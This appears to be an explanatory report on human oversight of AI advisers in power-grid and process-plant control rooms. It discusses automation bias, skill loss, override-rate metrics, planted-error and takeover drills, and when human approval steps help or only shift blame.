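The AI's advantage shrank when the formaldehyde plant produced a flood of alarms. Accuracy fell, workload rose, and participants found it hard to follow the recommended values precisely. This is a problem for a grid, because a storm can set off hundreds of alarms at once. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the AI act alone at such moments or having people handle the problem manually. Letting the AI act alone would raise its autonomy when nobody has time to watch it, so the utility would have to review and grade it as a closed-loop system from the start.

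*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. "Consensual operation" and "high automation" gave the best combined results. The name "consensual operation" suggests that a person must agree to the system's actions. If so, the result suggests that requiring approval need not hurt performance when the task allows time for it.

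### From checking to clicking

Good average results can hide what happens when the advice is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator does what the software wrongly recommends. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the software raised no alarm. Reviewing recommendations more carefully can prevent errors of commission but not errors of omission, because in those cases there is no recommendation to review.

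NERC describes an operator who checks each recommendation at first but gradually starts clicking to accept them without checking. If the first 300 recommendations are right, spending four minutes checking the next one looks like a waste of time, especially when the operator has other work to do.

It is less clear how strong the bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators know the equipment and bear the consequences of their decisions. But experts in a study know they are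 being watched, and a short study cannot show the decline that NERC describes, which takes months.

The formaldehyde experiment can't settle the question. The researchers designed the AI's control values to be close to ideal, so following them was nearly always right. The experiment measured how much good advice helps, but it doesn't show how many participants would have followed a bad value.

The opposite problem, ignoring good advice, also turned up on this simulator. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed 92 people, mostly master's students, in four groups with different alarms and procedures. Only one group had the AI. (The 47 students were probably two of these groups, so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

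Several people in the AI group didn't notice the AI's suggestions straight away, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time. When people tried to follow both, they sometimes thought the two conflicted, lost trust in the AI and stopped using it. A utility that adds an AI adviser without removing or rewriting the old procedure could easily create the same confusion.

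Poor screen design also kept some participants from doing what they intended. One participant meant to close a window but clicked the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. An off switch for an AI system needs to be easy to find but hard to press by mistake.

### Out of the loop and out of practice

These problems are much older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to handle rare emergencies without the practice that would prepare them. They must also watch for something that hardly ever happens, which people do badly. Later research summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that people give less attention to whatever they have automated.

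An operator who is out of the loop has to work out the state of the grid before taking over, and there may not be enough time. The formaldehyde experiment shows how operators can start to fall out of the loop even when the AI only gives advice. The group with the AI scored lower on two measures of situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures. The paper's summary reports that awareness improved, but this contradicts its detailed results and discussion.

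Within the AI group, however, people who followed the recommended values more closely tended to score higher on one of the awareness measures, as did those who found the AI easier to understand. Perhaps an adviser that explains itself can keep people informed, but the more capable students may also have been better at both using the AI and staying aware. CISA and its partners recommend asking for explanations but consider it an open question whether current techniques are good enough for OT.

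CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. At Yokkaichi, an operator who joined after the AI took over the column's two valves may never have adjusted them by hand in normal operation. If operators have to take over from the AI once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will handle a real takeover only about once every five years.

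The fallback affects how much skill people need. If conventional automation takes over, the operator mostly has to supervise it, but how well a manual fallback works depends on the crew's most recent practice.

### Evidence that oversight works

A record of approvals is weak evidence of human oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, distinguishes recording that oversight took place from being able to show what the person saw and could have done at the time. A utility can get better evidence from its logs and simulator.

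The first measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. It is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and operators reject 50, a healthy-sounding rate of 5%. Engineers then review all 1,000 and find that 40 were wrong, of which operators had rejected only ten. The operators caught a quarter of the bad advice, and 40 of their 50 rejections were of good advice. A lower override rate could be better if more of the rejections were of bad advice.

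To calculate this, the utility has to know which recommendations were wrong. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a control-room assistant for a particle detector at CERN that would collect some of this data. Operators would label each suggestion correct, partially correct or incorrect, and software would compare their commands with the AI's advice. An operator who wrongly accepts a suggestion will probably label it correct, so an engineer would need to check a sample of the labels.

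Planting errors in drills avoids that problem because the trainer knows the right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a design that a utility could copy. Participants identify an aircraft, see a recommendation that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and then confirm or change their answer. Someone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has shown automation bias. Recording a first answer takes time and makes people think harder than usual, so a utility should also run some drills without that step.

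These drills belong on a simulator, where a wrong recommendation can't reach equipment. They also need many trials. If crews catch 29 planted errors out of 29, the utility can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 90% of similar ones, because a crew with a 90% detection rate would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If they miss one, the utility needs more trials to reach the same confidence. The errors should be rare, because operators will be more suspicious than on an ordinary night if every fifth recommendation is wrong, and they should resemble mistakes the AI could really make.

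Takeover drills test whether people can meet the time budget. The trainer switches off the AI without warning and times how long the crew takes to bring the simulated grid under control. The slow results matter most. If the typical crew takes six minutes but one in 20 takes 18, about one takeover in 20 will exceed a 15-minute budget. Some drills should take place at night with the usual night staff.

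Time alone doesn't show whether the operator understood the situation. In simulator training with four utilities, trainers paused to ask operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes this work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and a plan to record which displays operators open after an event. Two scores compare the operator's steps with the best sequence:

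content accuracy = steps in both ÷ (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ number of shared steps

Suppose the best sequence after a generator trip is to check alarms, generation, power flow, voltage and equipment. The operator checks alarms, power flow, generation and then the weather. Three steps match, one is extra and two are missing, so content accuracy is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, allowing for other steps between them, so the order score is 67%. If operators who use an AI adviser start to leave out the voltage display, their content accuracy will fall, and the problem can be found before an accident. The best sequence is a matter of judgement, though, and an experienced operator may have a good reason to depart from it.

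Practice without the AI is the main remedy for lost skill. The utility could schedule regular shifts in which operators work manually, or have them practise on a simulator if manual operation would be costly or risky. Recording the date and result of each person's practice is more useful than a crew average, which can hide someone who hasn't practised for two years. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

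Staffing limits how much oversight operators can provide. If each recommendation takes five minutes to check and enter, ten an hour leave the operator ten minutes for everything else. The utility must then reduce the number of recommendations, add people or accept that operators will approve most of them unread. It should also base staffing on what the crew must do when the AI fails. If it cuts a post because the AI has taken over the work, the remaining operators will have to absorb that work during a failure, which may come during an emergency.

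### The approver who takes the blame

Critics of human approval argue that it often makes things worse, because the approver adds delay and rarely has time to find a mistake, yet is still held responsible for the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related point about judges, doctors and recruiters, who can remain formally responsible for a decision while the system shapes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel. This arrangement can be convenient for a supplier or manager, because an AI failure is then treated as the operator's error.

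The delay argument depends on numbers that a utility can estimate. Suppose a dispatch system proposes 1,000 urgent commands a year, of which ten are dangerous. A careful approver stops eight of the ten but approves 30 of the good commands too late. The approver is worth having if a dangerous command does more than 30 ÷ 8, or 3.75, times as much harm as a delayed good one. That is likely if the dangerous command blacks out a district and the delay only wastes fuel, but unlikely if the delay causes the blackout.

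An approver who clicks within two seconds causes hardly any delay but may stop only one of the ten. The critics' description fits this case best, since the utility gets almost no protection and the operator still gets the blame.

But these are arguments against bad approval steps. When there is time for review, people can catch errors that the software misses, as the grid staff did in most of Anderson and colleagues' scenarios. Making regular decisions also keeps operators familiar with the grid, which CISA and its partners consider critical in an emergency. Removing the approver from a slow dispatch decision would lose both benefits to save a few minutes that nobody needs.

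The critics are right about fast actions, and about slow ones where the operator has no independent information. In those cases a utility should remove the approval step, review the system as closed-loop control and assign responsibility accordingly. For the voltage controller, the engineer who approved the permitted range would be responsible for what the software does within it, and managers for staffing and training. The operator would be responsible for switching the controller off when there is a clear sign of trouble and enough time to act.
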